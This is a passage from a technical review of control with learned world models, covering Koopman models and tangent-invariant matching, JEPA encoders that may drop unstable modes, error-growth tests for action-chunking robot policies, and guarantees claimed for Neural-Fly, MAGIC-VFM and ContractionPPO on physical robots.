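For the physical robots, the simulator was an approximation fitted to 20 recorded trajectories per robot. Cho and colleagues tested a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged walker with 23 state variables, each on one new path from five starting points. CARL had the lowest error on all three. Sun and colleagues' method failed to follow the path on the wheeled robot and diverged in several of the walker's runs, while PPO made the wheeled robot jitter. All three methods had large errors on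 the drone, and the two baselines soon left the permitted flight area. An onboard position controller tracked targets computed from the drone policy's commands, so the policy did not control the motors directly. A well-tuned classical controller might have done as well on these paths, but Cho and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

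## Simulation tests of controllers designed on learned world models

A designer can apply LQR or MPC directly to a learned world model instead of training an agent by reinforcement learning. Because the plant's equations are unknown, the obvious way to check such a controller is to run it on the model, but this check can miss instability on the plant. In one set of simulations from 2026, which included 40 models of a common type, every controller designed on those models was stable on its model but unstable on the plant.

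### The latent loop and the deployed loop

The models in this section have an encoder Φ, which turns a measurement x into a latent state z = Φ(x), and a predictor, which computes the next latent state from z and the action u. A feedback rule u = −Kz creates two closed loops. In the latent loop, the encoder runs only once, at the start, and each predicted latent state becomes the next z. In the deployed loop, the plant produces the next state, and the encoder computes a new z from it at every step.

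The two loops can behave differently because the latent loop can reach values of z that no state of the plant produces. Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, illustrate this with the plant

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.2x(t)² + u(t)

and an encoder that outputs two numbers, z₁ = x and z₂ = x². The learned model is

z₁(t+1) = 1.1z₁ + 0.2z₂ + u, z₂(t+1) = −0.1z₁ + 0.9z₂ − 0.75u.

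The first equation predicts x exactly. The second is a poor approximation for small x, because x² hardly changes near zero, whereas the model changes z₂ in proportion to x and u. LQR with equal weights gives about u = −0.02z₁ + 0.86z₂, so the feedback depends almost entirely on z₂.

This works in the latent loop, which is stable because its eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.38. Starting from x = 0.01, the model predicts z₂ = −0.0008 after one step, and the negative z₂ makes the controller push x back toward zero. On the plant, however, z₂ is a square, so it can't be negative and is negligible near zero. That leaves only −0.02x of feedback, and small offsets grow by about 8% per step. After 30 steps, the model predicts an offset of 0.003, while the plant's offset has reached 1.29.

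### Matching the plant to first order

The example is a small Koopman model. In 1931, Bernard Koopman showed that nonlinear dynamics become linear if one follows functions of the state instead of the state itself, although this generally takes infinitely many functions. A Koopman model makes do with a finite number, which a neural network usually learns. Its latent state contains the physical state and the learned functions, and its predictor is linear:

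z(t+1) = A_z z(t) + B_z u(t).

LQR therefore applies directly, and MPC becomes a convex problem, which typically took about seven microseconds to solve in one of Abuduweili and Liu's tests.

A finite set of functions rarely reproduces the dynamics exactly, so the question is which errors matter for stability. Let A and B be the plant's Jacobians at the target, and let J be the Jacobian of the encoder there. Abuduweili and Liu require

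A_z J = JA and B_z = JB,

a condition they call tangent invariance. For a small displacement v of the plant, JAv is the result of letting the plant move and then encoding its new state, and A_z Jv is the result of encoding first and then predicting. The two must agree to first order, and so must the effects of a small action.

In the example, J is (1, 0) because x² has slope zero at the origin. The second equation of the model must therefore have no linear terms in z₁ or u. Deleting them and repeating the LQR calculation gives about u = −0.70z₁ − 0.20z₂. Near the target, each step now reduces the plant's offset to 40% of its previous value.

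The proof that this works in general is short. The deployed loop has the Jacobian F = A − BKJ, and the latent loop has the matrix A_z − B_zK. The two conditions together imply

(A_z − B_zK)J = JF.

If v is an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, then Jv is an eigenvector of the latent loop with the same eigenvalue. (Jv is nonzero because the latent state contains the physical state.) Every eigenvalue of the deployed loop is therefore also an eigenvalue of the latent loop, so the plant is stable near the target if all the latent eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value.

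Learned models satisfy the last equation only approximately, so the theorem also gives a margin. Let d be the norm of the smallest change, real or complex, to the latent loop's matrix that would put an eigenvalue on the unit circle. If the two sides of the equation differ by less than d in norm, stability still carries over. For the faulty model in the example, the difference is 0.083 and d is at most 0.023, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

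The matching condition also rules out latent models that are stable by construction, which are popular, when the target is unstable. At such a target, A has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, and A_z must have the same one. A contracting network can't reproduce the cart's slope of 1.2 for the same reason. A pendulum's hanging and upright positions have different linearisations, so a single pair A_z, B_z cannot match both exactly. Adding a bilinear term, which lets the effect of the action depend on z, removes this obstacle.

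Abduweili and Liu build the condition into a method called Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK). It estimates A and B by regression on recorded transitions near the target, then constructs A_z and B_z so that they match these estimates after every training update. Near the target, the resulting feedback is the same as ordinary LQR for the fitted linearisation, so the neural network can improve on LQR only farther away.

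### Good predictions from unstable controllers

The tests used four simulated plants: two versions of a cart balancing a pole, a cart balancing two poles end to end, and an upright double pendulum. Abuduweili and Liu trained ten models of each type for each plant. The table shows how many of each ten gave a controller that was stable on the plant.

| Model | Cart-pole (equations) | Cart-pole (MuJoCo) | Double cart-pole | Double pendulum |
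|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Koopman with a penalty on latent prediction error | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Koopman, stable by construction (each of two methods) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary neural network with MPC | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| TIK | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All 40 standard Koopman controllers were stable in the latent loop. On the double cart-pole, the model behind one of these controllers predicted recovery from a tilt of 0.6°, but the simulated poles fell. A short test might miss the instability because it can develop slowly. In runs on the first cart-pole, small deviations under the standard controllers typically grew by 2% per 0.02-second step, doubling in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds without any control.

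Prediction error did not show which models would produce working controllers. On the first cart-pole, the error 14 steps ahead was 0.013 for the standard model and 0.012 for the model with the extra penalty, yet all ten controllers designed on the standard model failed and all ten designed on the penalized model worked. The ordinary neural network had lower prediction errors on the double cart-pole and the double pendulum, but only one of its 20 controllers for those systems was stable.

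Several simpler remedies failed too. Changing the LQR weight on the input from 0.01 to 100 left 39 of the 40 standard controllers unstable at every setting. Penalising the mismatch in derivatives during training, rather than removing it exactly, left 45 of 46 unstable. More data from closed-loop runs did not help much by themselves: without matching, only two of 30 controllers were stable, compared with all 39 TIK controllers that completed the same training. (One TIK run diverged during training.)

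A safety filter that predicts with the faulty model has the same problem. The filtered controller still broke limits in 41% of cart-pole runs when the filter used the standard Koopman model, but in none when it used the fitted linearisation.

### Checking stability from recorded data

The counts in the table rely on the simulator's true Jacobians. Abuduweili and Liu derive a test that uses recorded transitions instead. The test bounds the error in the fitted closed-loop Jacobian, given limits on the plant's curvature and the measurement noise. If this bound is smaller than any change to the fitted Jacobian that could move an eigenvalue across the unit circle, the fitted and real loops are either both stable or both unstable.

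All 20 TIK controllers passed the test in each of six settings with different plants and data. With noise of up to 10⁻⁶ on the double cart-pole, none of the 20 passed, although all were stable. A 16-bit angle sensor has steps of about 10⁻⁴ radians, much larger than this noise, which Abuduweili and Liu call high. The test may therefore seldom be conclusive on real hardware.

An inconclusive test is safe, but the curvature limits are a more serious weakness because Abuduweili and Liu estimated them from data. In 20 of 100 fits near the target on the single cart-pole, the estimate was below the simulator's actual curvature. The theorem's assumptions did not hold in those cases, although the resulting error bounds still covered the true Jacobian errors. The paper therefore treats these results as empirical checks rather than formal certificates.

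### Larger movements

To test larger deviations, Abuduweili and Liu had a planner swing up a pole from a low or hanging position without exceeding limits on the cart's force and travel. Near the top, the controller switched to linear feedback once the state entered a region that, according to the estimated bounds, it would not leave. All 6,982 simulated runs that entered such a region converged without breaking a limit afterwards.

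With TIK's bilinear model, the planner succeeded in every swing-up run at a computing budget of 2 milliseconds per step and in 88% of runs at 0.25 milliseconds. With an ordinary neural network, the success rate was 91% at budgets of 0.5 milliseconds or more, but the network was too slow for the shortest budget. The comparison favours TIK somewhat, because exploration settings were tuned only for its planner.

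Simpler methods did as well or better in other tests. MPC with TIK succeeded in 4% of runs from tilted starts on the double cart-pole when trained on the original data, and in 83% after training on additional data near the target and from closed-loop runs. Fitted LQR succeeded in 90%. TIK and linear MPC based on one linearisation both reached all six goals on a simulated seven-joint arm within a budget of 1 millisecond. Matching derivatives repaired the Koopman models, but a designer who only needs to hold a plant near a fixed point can use the fitted linearisation instead.

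### Latent states that omit an unstable mode

The latent states of these Koopman models include the full physical state. A world model trained on images has no such safeguard, and its encoder may discard information that a controller needs. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, examine this risk for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. The basic training loss is the average of

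‖P(z(t), u(t)) − z(t+1)‖²,

where P is the predictor and the encoder computes both z(t) and z(t+1). An encoder that gave the same output for every image would make this loss zero. To prevent that, a second term called SIGReg pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions.

Neither term requires the encoder to keep unstable modes. Suppose the cart from the first section carries a flexible antenna whose deflection s follows s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + u(t), and the latent state z is a single number. An encoder that outputs s, scaled to unit variance, makes the next latent state perfectly predictable. If the recorded deflections are Gaussian, it also minimises the SIGReg term. The latent loop is stable, but z contains no information about the cart's position, which grows by 20% per step without feedback. An encoder that outputs the position could reach the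 same minimum training loss if the recorded positions were Gaussian.

Toso and colleagues prove the general version for linear plants and encoders. A controller that receives only z can stabilise the plant exactly when no unstable or marginally stable mode is invisible to the encoder, that is, when no nonzero vector v satisfies

Av = λv with |λ| ≥ 1, and Ev = 0,

where E is the matrix that maps the physical state to z. They then construct plants and data distributions for which an encoder that discards every unstable mode minimises both training terms. This proves that the loss permits the failure, though not that training will usually produce it.

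### Reconstructing the actions

To remedy this, they train another network to reconstruct a sequence of H actions from the first and last latent states. They call this endpoint inverse dynamics. If the plant is linear, the reconstruction is exact, and the training data contain sufficiently varied actions from each starting state, the theorem guarantees that the encoder distinguishes all state directions that the actions can reach within H steps.

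If two action sequences from the same starting state led to different final states with the same latent state, the reconstruction network would receive identical inputs and could not output both sequences correctly. Exact reconstruction therefore preserves any unstable mode that feedback can correct, provided H is large enough to make that mode reachable.

Exactly reconstructing H actions with m components each requires at least mH latent numbers, and mH cannot exceed the number of state variables. But too short a sequence can let a faulty encoder pass. This happens in the antenna example with H = 1, because the deflection alone reveals the action: u(t) = s(t+1) − 0.5s(t). With H = 2, a single latent number cannot encode both actions, and an encoder with two latent numbers must keep both the deflection and the position. In their experiments, Toso and colleagues add action reconstruction as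 an objective but do not require it to be exact.

A second theorem shows that the effects of actions along unstable modes accumulate as H grows and, under some further conditions, eventually dominate all others. If each action in the antenna example is random with variance 1, then after ten steps the actions' effect on the cart's position has a standard deviation of 9.2, while their effect on the antenna has a standard deviation of only 1.2. Toso and colleagues argue that this makes unstable directions the easiest to identify.

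The theorem is about the plant's response, not the minimum of the training loss. Without noise, scale makes no difference to an ideal reconstruction network. If the latent state holds only one number, storing either the position or the deflection explains exactly one tenth of the variance of the ten actions. In practice, noise and gradient descent may favour the larger response. In a synthetic linear test with a one-number latent state, training with action reconstruction preserved the unstable direction, while training with SIGReg did not.

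### When planners succeed and LQR fails

The main experiment used a nonlinear cart-pole, with images and physical measurements as inputs. Each model supplied a linearisation for LQR and predictions for two MPC planners. One planner sampled many action sequences and refined the best, and the other improved a sequence by gradient descent. A trial succeeded if the state norm was at most 0.7 after 300 steps.

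| Training objective | LQR | Sampling planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction and SIGReg | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-step prediction, action reconstruction and SIGReg | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Action reconstruction thus raised LQR's success from 0% to 100%, but the planners hardly needed it to succeed. They could not have corrected the unstable mode if the latent state had contained no trace of it, so the SIGReg models must have kept some information about the mode while having the wrong local linearisation. The LQR controller from the multi-step SIGReg model did stabilise the pole in a small neighbourhood of the upright position, which supports this reading. The experiment is therefore better evidence for wrong derivatives than for the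 complete loss of information described by the theorem.

The planners can tolerate such errors because they compare the predicted results of whole action sequences. A wrong slope at one point does little harm if the model still ranks the candidate sequences correctly and the planner soon gets a new measurement. LQR uses only the model's slope, but it needs far less computation, so the difference matters for a robot that has to react within a millisecond.

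Each percentage comes from ten trials, as in Chou and colleagues' rope experiment, so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The contrast for LQR is much too large to be chance, but the difference between 90% and 100% for the gradient planner could easily be chance. Unlike Abuduweili and Liu's tests, which used ten separately trained models per plant, these repeated trials do not show how much results vary with training.

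Toso and colleagues also ran tests on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that must continually correct its gait. Action reconstruction improved a sampling planner's results here too. The table shows averages over ten trials.

| Model used by the planner | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Final torso height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 3.61 | 14.43 | 1.21 |
| One-step prediction and SIGReg | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
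| Multi-step prediction and SIGReg | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| One-step prediction and action reconstruction | 2.91 | 9.15 | 0.92 |

The gain in distance is large, but the gait was probably not stable in every trial. The torso finished almost 30 centimetres lower than with the true dynamics. Average distance divided by average speed is about 3.1 seconds with action reconstruction and 4.0 seconds with the true dynamics, which suggests that some trials ended early in a fall.

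### A Koopman model for a humanoid

The choice between the two loops also arises when a policy learns from imagined trajectories. In *Why Koopman Structure Does Not Help Differentiable World Models*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow 40 motion clips totaling 2.45 hours. The training method runs the policy in a world model for 32 steps, then differentiates through the whole sequence to compute how each action affects the tracking reward. They replaced the usual neural network world model with a bilinear Koopman model and left the rest of the method unchanged.

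The Koopman model did not improve on the ordinary network. Averaged over three training runs, the policies collected 82.3% of the maximum tracking reward with the Koopman model and 83.0% with the ordinary network. On identical data, the Koopman model's one-step error was 1.3 to 1.6 times the ordinary network's. Training with the Koopman model was about 15% slower.

Long predictions in the latent space were unusable. The learned latent dynamics had a spectral radius of about 2, compared with about 1.08 for the robot's own falling mode, so errors exploded within eight steps. Ge and colleagues therefore also tried a version with bounded latent dynamics. After 4,000 training iterations, policies reached 26% of the maximum reward when the encoder ran only at the start of each imagined trajectory, as in the latent loop. They reached 68% when it ran every eight steps and 71% when it ran at every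 step, which imitates the deployed loop.

Encoding at every step has a cost, because it never uses the linear latent dynamics for more than one step. What remains is a model in which the predicted change in the state has the form

a(x) + M(x)u,

a straight-line function of the action at each state. The true dynamics are curved over the range of actions that the policy takes, so the best straight line depends on which action the policy is about to choose. The state alone does not always determine that action, because the policy also uses past observations and the next frames of the clip.

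Ge and colleagues confirmed this by linearising the ordinary network. A linearisation at the policy's own action was as accurate as the network, but one at the average action in the data had 31 times the error. Giving the Koopman model the policy's intended action as an extra input removed most of its disadvantage. TIK uses a similar remedy, fixing the linearisation at the target, but a humanoid that follows a motion clip has no single target to use.

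The experiment does not show that Koopman models are useless for control, because the policy was a neural network and so could not benefit from the fast convex planning that a linear model allows. The reward also depended only weakly on model accuracy. The Koopman model's eight-step error during training was about 50% higher than the ordinary network's, yet the policies performed almost equally well.

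### Heavier bodies and weaker motors

Linear structure is also supposed to make it quicker to adapt to a changed plant, because least squares can update a linear model directly. Ge and colleagues tested this by increasing the humanoid's torso mass and inertia by 50%, reducing its motor strength by 20%, or doing both. They then adapted each world model with between 128 and 800,000 transitions from the changed robot.

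The ordinary network was more accurate than the Koopman model with every adaptation method that worked for both. Updating the Koopman model's linear dynamics improved accuracy by at most 6% over refitting only its output layer, and only with the largest data sets. Ge and colleagues also used the adapted models to correct the policy's actions while the robot moved. At each control step, the program predicted the next eight steps and adjusted the actions by gradient descent. With both changes in place, this correction raised the reward over the first 30 seconds of each clip from about 70% to about 85% of the maximum with either model. Planning in the Koopman model's latent space gave a reward five percentage points lower and was no faster.

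The one exception in the Koopman model's favour came when the robot had both a heavier torso and weaker motors and nothing was adapted. Policies trained with the Koopman model then earned 54% of the maximum reward, compared with 41% for those trained with the ordinary network. The difference appeared in all three training runs. With only one of the two changes, the results overlapped. Ge and colleagues do not identify a cause.

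Abuduweili and Liu varied friction and mass in simulations of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 35 state variables. The robot had to return to one of seven standing postures after a push. TIK succeeded in 67% of 150 runs on the original robot, 73% with changed friction, 74% with 20% more mass and 57% with 20% less. Each figure has a sampling error of about ±8 percentage points, so the changes had little clear effect.

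But the robustness may not come from matching derivatives. On the original robot, a Koopman model with the same smooth encoder and tightened constraints but no derivative matching succeeded in 77% of runs. Abuduweili and Liu tested the competing methods only on the original robot, so the experiment can't show which method copes best with change. The robot also fell in 21% of runs with TIK, compared with 4% with MPC using an ordinary neural network. The stability test was inconclusive in all 150 cases. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics, which may not hold when feet make and break contact.

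### New colours, sizes and shapes

A change in appearance can destabilise the deployed loop even if the plant stays the same, because the encoder is part of the feedback. Suppose a camera-based encoder normally outputs the cart's position, z = x, and the policy is u = −0.7z. If new lighting reduces the output to 0.2x, the feedback becomes −0.14x, and the cart's offset grows by 6% per step. If the lighting instead adds 0.1 to the output, the loop remains stable but the cart settles at an offset of −0.14.

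*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform for controlled tests of this kind. The platform can change colours, lighting, sizes and shapes, as well as physical properties such as mass, friction and gravity, one at a time or together. In the paper's case study, a planner uses a world model to push a T-shaped block to a goal position (the Push-T task). LeWorldModel and PLDM are JEPAs that learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. The table gives the planner's success rates.

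| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Recolouring the background cut the success rate of the two JEPAs from about half to 6%, although background colour does not affect how the block moves. The drop must therefore come from the encoder or from the predictor's response to unfamiliar latent states. A new size or shape can also change the physics of pushing, so the results in those rows may reflect both the new appearance and the new physics. DINO-WM's success rate fell less when colours changed, but it was much lower to begin with.

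In Maes and colleagues' standard Push-T test, the three models achieved success rates of 94%, 78% and 92%, so the second test was probably harder even without a change, and its baseline needs some caution. The success rates under changed conditions are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs each. If so, differences of less than about 15 percentage points between two rates could be due to chance. The two JEPAs' drops in the background row are far larger.

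Maes and colleagues also examined whether prediction error could be used to predict failure. They ran 256 trials at each of four levels of familiarity, from training trajectories to random ones with all the variations combined. Prediction errors rose as conditions became less familiar, but at each level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A threshold on average prediction error would therefore have been a poor way to decide when to stop the robot.

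## Error growth measured in robot policies and tracking on physical robots

Making one action slightly wrong and measuring whether the resulting error grows tests a policy more directly than measuring prediction error does. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, ran this test in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. The results bear on Zhang and colleagues' action-chunking theorem, which assumes that the plant damps small errors by itself while the robot executes several actions without feedback.

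### One wrong action at a time

Each measurement starts two simulations from the same state. The nominal branch replays a recorded sequence of actions. The perturbed branch replays the same sequence, but with random noise added to the translation part of the first action, which moves the gripper without rotating it. The noise is about as large as a trained policy's error on held-out demonstrations, so it resembles a mistake that the policy could really make. Goyal then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the branches over a window of K steps:

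log(distance after j steps) ≈ c + λj

The slope λ is the growth rate, averaged over eight perturbed branches. A state gets a definite label only if its rate passes two gates:

1. λ must be at least ln 2/K in size, so that the fitted line doubles or halves the gap over the window.
2. λ must be at least 2.365 times its standard error, which corresponds to 95% confidence with eight branches.

States that pass both gates are classified as stable if λ is negative and unstable if it is positive, and all others are unresolved. With K = 24, the first gate is 0.029, so a gap that shrinks by 2% per step counts as unresolved.

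Goyal measures the effect of feedback by letting the policy replan at every step in both branches. Some policies draw their actions at random, so the two branches share the same random numbers. Otherwise the branches would drift apart even without the added error.

### Few clearly stable states

Four of the tasks come from robomimic, four from MimicGen, and four from RoboCasa. MimicGen uses a program to generate new demonstrations from human ones, and RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks. The table shows the open-loop labels for states in the demonstrations, as a range across the four tasks in each group.

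| Benchmark | Stable (24 steps) | Unresolved (24 steps) | Unstable (24 steps) | Stable (8 steps) | Unstable (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robomimic | 0–3% | 67–82% | 15–31% | 0–2% | 61–70% |
| MimicGen | 0–6% | 69–82% | 18–30% | 0–6% | 40–75% |
| RoboCasa | 0–3% | 92–96% | 3–7% | 1–3% | 74–85% |

States that are clearly stable are rare whichever window is used. The table covers about 559,000 states, but 60% of them come from a single coffee-making task. Neighbouring states in a demonstration are also too similar to count as independent evidence. States that the policies reached on their own gave similar results. On robomimic's lifting task, for example, 25% of those states were unstable over 24 steps, compared with 21% of the states in the demonstrations.

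The share of unstable states depends heavily on the length of the window. In RoboCasa, the share falls from about 80% to about 5% when the window grows from 8 to 24 steps, because the branches separate quickly at first and then stay roughly the same distance apart. A growth rate fitted to the first few steps therefore can't be extrapolated.

A harmless delay in the arm can produce the same pattern. Suppose a wrong action shifts the gripper's target by 1 cm, and the arm covers 30% of the remaining distance at each step. The gap after j steps is 1 − 0.7ʲ cm, which never exceeds 1 cm. Over 8 steps, the fitted rate is 0.14, well above the gate of 0.087, so the state counts as unstable. Over 24 steps, the rate is 0.026, just below the gate of 0.029, so the same state is unresolved. Contact with objects can cause real error growth, and the labels do not distinguish that growth from the effect of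 a delay.

### Consequences for action chunking

The measurements cast doubt on the assumption that the plant contracts without feedback, with one factor ρ below 1 for every state. The measured rates vary widely within each task, and few states show clear contraction. An unstable label alone does not refute the assumption, because exponential incremental stability allows a gap to grow by a constant factor C before it shrinks. But a gap that stays the same size, as in the delayed arm, violates it.

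Some unresolved states may contract too slowly for the test to detect, but the theorem would still not explain why short chunks work there. The slowest contraction that passes the first gate is a halving in 24 steps. At that rate, the formula from the section on demonstrations requires chunks of about 180 actions if C and the policy's Lipschitz constant are both 1, whereas the policies in these tests produced chunks of 8 to 24 actions.

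The theorem's proof is unaffected because it assumes a stable plant. Zhang and colleagues' result on adding noise during demonstrations is also unaffected, because it allows an unstable plant. Chunks may help for other reasons, for instance because the actions within a chunk are more consistent with one another.

Replanning did not reliably correct the errors either. In the ten tasks with a trained policy, only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable when the policy replanned at every step. Almost no states had errors that grew without feedback but clearly shrank with it. More often, replanning changed a state's label from unstable to unresolved. In six of the ten tasks, however, the open-loop rates for the policy's own chunks were measured over 8 steps and the replanned rates over 24, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the longer window.

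Goyal suggests training policies on perturbed states so that they learn to recover, but does not train such a policy to see whether its labels improve. The suggestion fits Zhang and colleagues' results with added noise.

A growing error does not necessarily make the task fail. If a 1 mm gap doubles while the gripper crosses open space, the robot may still succeed, but the same gap could matter when the robot hangs a tool on a hook. The study does not test whether unstable states lead to more failures, and it leaves out errors in rotation and grip timing. It is a single-author preprint based entirely on simulation, so other groups need to repeat it.

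The labels could still be useful while a robot is running. Goyal trained a network to predict them from camera images and joint measurements. On states from demonstrations and rollouts, the network ranked a random unstable state above a random stable one 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. It was much worse at predicting the growth rate itself.

### Neural-Fly

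Tests on physical robots add delays, sensor noise and air currents that a simulator may leave out. The standard reference for learned control in wind is *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which reports flights of Neural-Fly on a 2.6 kg drone.

Like the later planner of Lapandić and colleagues, Neural-Fly models the wind force as φa, with a fixed network φ and coefficients a that change with the wind. O'Connell and colleagues trained φ on 12 minutes of flight in six constant winds of up to 6.1 m/s. A second network was trained to predict the wind from φ's output, and φ was penalised when the prediction was accurate. This moved information specific to each wind out of φ and into a.

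During flight, the controller subtracts the estimated force φâ and updates the estimate by

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

Here y is the measured force, s is the combined position and velocity error from the robot-arm example, P describes the uncertainty about a, and R the expected noise and model error. The three terms have the same roles as in Lapandić and colleagues' update: a pull toward zero, then corrections for the prediction error and the tracking error. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error converges exponentially to a ball of radius at most

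max over time of [C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)],

where d is the part of the force that φ cannot represent and ε is the measurement noise. The term λ‖a‖ is the cost of pulling the estimate toward zero. It loosens the bound when the coefficients are large, even if the wind is constant.

The drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel, completing each lap in 6.28 seconds. The table gives the root-mean-square position error in centimetres over six laps in each wind.

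| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear control with integral term | 11.9 | 10.7 | 16.3 | 23.9 | 31.2 |
| INDI | 7.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 13.0 |
| Neural-Fly without a learned network | 5.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
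| Neural-Fly | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.6 |

INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion) and L1 adaptive control both estimate the unknown force directly, without a learned model. Neural-Fly had the lowest error in all five conditions, including winds twice as fast as any in its training data. In the varying wind, adding the learned network to the adaptation law reduced the error by 40%. But at 12.1 m/s, Neural-Fly's advantage over INDI was only 12%.

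The 85 cm wide drone also flew through gates 110 cm wide. Outdoors, using satellite positioning in winds of up to about 17 km/h, its mean error was 7.5 cm.

These results compare the controllers with one another, not with a numerical value of the bound. Calculating that value for the strongest wind, 12.1 m/s, would require the largest force that φ fails to represent at that speed, which is outside its training range. The bound also limits the largest eventual error, while the table gives average errors, which can be small even when the error is briefly large.

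At least one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold exactly on the drone. The theorem treats the commanded force as acting immediately, but O'Connell and colleagues measured a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication alone. The drone also needs time to turn so that its thrust points in the right direction. One could count the effect of these delays as part of d, but then d would depend on what the controller does.

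### Promised and measured errors on other robots

Ground robots face changes in terrain and wear as well as wind. *MAGIC-VFM* (Lupu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) extends the Neural-Fly approach to vehicles by giving the network features from camera images of the ground. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot to hold a handstand, using PPO with a penalty for violating a contraction inequality. The table compares their guarantees and results with those of Neural-Fly.

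| Work | Robot and conditions | Promised | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connell and colleagues | Drone; five wind conditions, six laps each | Position error converges to a ball, with its radius given in symbols | Root-mean-square error of 3.2 to 9.4 cm |
| Lupu and colleagues | Tracked vehicle and car-like robot; slopes, slippery ground, degraded tracks | Velocity and parameter errors converge to a bounded ball | Better tracking than an adaptive controller without camera features |
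| Zinage and colleagues | Four-legged robot; moving platform, and winds of 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 m/s | State error converges to a ball that depends on the disturbance | Robot stayed within 0.8 m of its starting point |

We cannot subtract the measured error from a guaranteed error bound in any of these rows. The 0.8 metres in the last row is the radius of a circle that Zinage and colleagues chose for the task, not a value calculated from their theorem.

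Lupu and colleagues' controller adapts its estimate of how the inputs affect the vehicle. With slip κ, the vehicle moves at its track speed divided by 1 + κ. At κ = 1 it moves at half the commanded speed, so the controller must command twice the desired speed. The same adaptation can compensate for a worn track that turns too slowly. The camera can show a change in terrain, but deep and shallow sand may look the same, so the vehicle still has to adapt while driving.

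Lupu and colleagues identified the vehicle's response times and input gains on the hardware, which partly checks the theorem's model. They also assumed that the vehicle turns about its centre. The control law inverts the estimated effect of the inputs, which is impossible if the tracks slip so completely that the inputs have no effect.

ContractionPPO's guarantee has a more basic problem, a sign error in the proof of Theorem 1. The rate α enters the proof with a plus sign but appears in the final bound with a minus sign. As a result, the theorem concludes that the robot contracts at rate α if α is larger than a sum of constants describing the dynamics, policy and metric, so a faster rate makes the condition easier to meet when it should make it harder. For example, with the metric M = 1, the closed-loop system dx/dt = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 satisfies the condition for α = 5,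 because the constants add up to 4. Yet trajectories that start at 0.1 and −0.1 move apart and approach 1 and −1. With the sign corrected, the bound is never negative, so the theorem cannot be used to prove contraction for any system.

A second theorem assumes contraction and bounds the effect of disturbances, but the bound is too small by a factor of two. For dx/dt = −x + d, where d is a constant disturbance, the bound on the eventual error is d/2, while the actual error is d.

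A physical argument also casts doubt on the claim that the robot contracts. The theory includes the robot's position in the state, but the policy is described as observing only the joint angles. On a uniform, level floor, two identical robots that start 10 cm apart in the same posture would therefore choose the same actions and stay 10 cm apart, whereas contraction requires the gap to shrink.

The moving-platform test provides some evidence for the training method, because the ContractionPPO policy stayed inside the circle while policies trained with three other methods drifted out. The wind tests involved only the ContractionPPO policy, so they do not show whether the contraction penalty helped. If each wind speed was tested once, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% at 95% confidence. The simulated results are unclear because the paper's table lists no failures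 in 2,500 runs, but its text gives an average failure rate of 10%.

### Testing a bound on hardware

A bound is easiest to test if the designer fixes it as a number before the run. *Learning from Demonstration via Spatiotemporal Tubes for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2026) fixes its bound as a tube around a reference path. In each coordinate, the tube extends λσ(t) to either side of a centre μ(t), and the theorem guarantees that the state stays inside at all times if two feasibility conditions hold. The paper also describes experiments on mobile robots with varying platforms and disturbances. An experimenter can compare the measured state with the edge of the tube throughout such a run. If the state crosses the edge by more than the measurement error, either at least one assumption was false on that robot or the proof is wrong.

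A measured error far below the bound suggests that the bound is conservative, but only for the disturbances in the test. The cart from the first section, with u = −0.7x and pushes of at most 0.1, has an error bound of 0.2. If the pushes alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the size of its offset settles at about 0.07, and the bound looks three times too large. A constant push of 0.1 brings the offset to 0.2, so the bound is exact. A fair test therefore has to include the worst disturbances for the particular controller and measure their strength.

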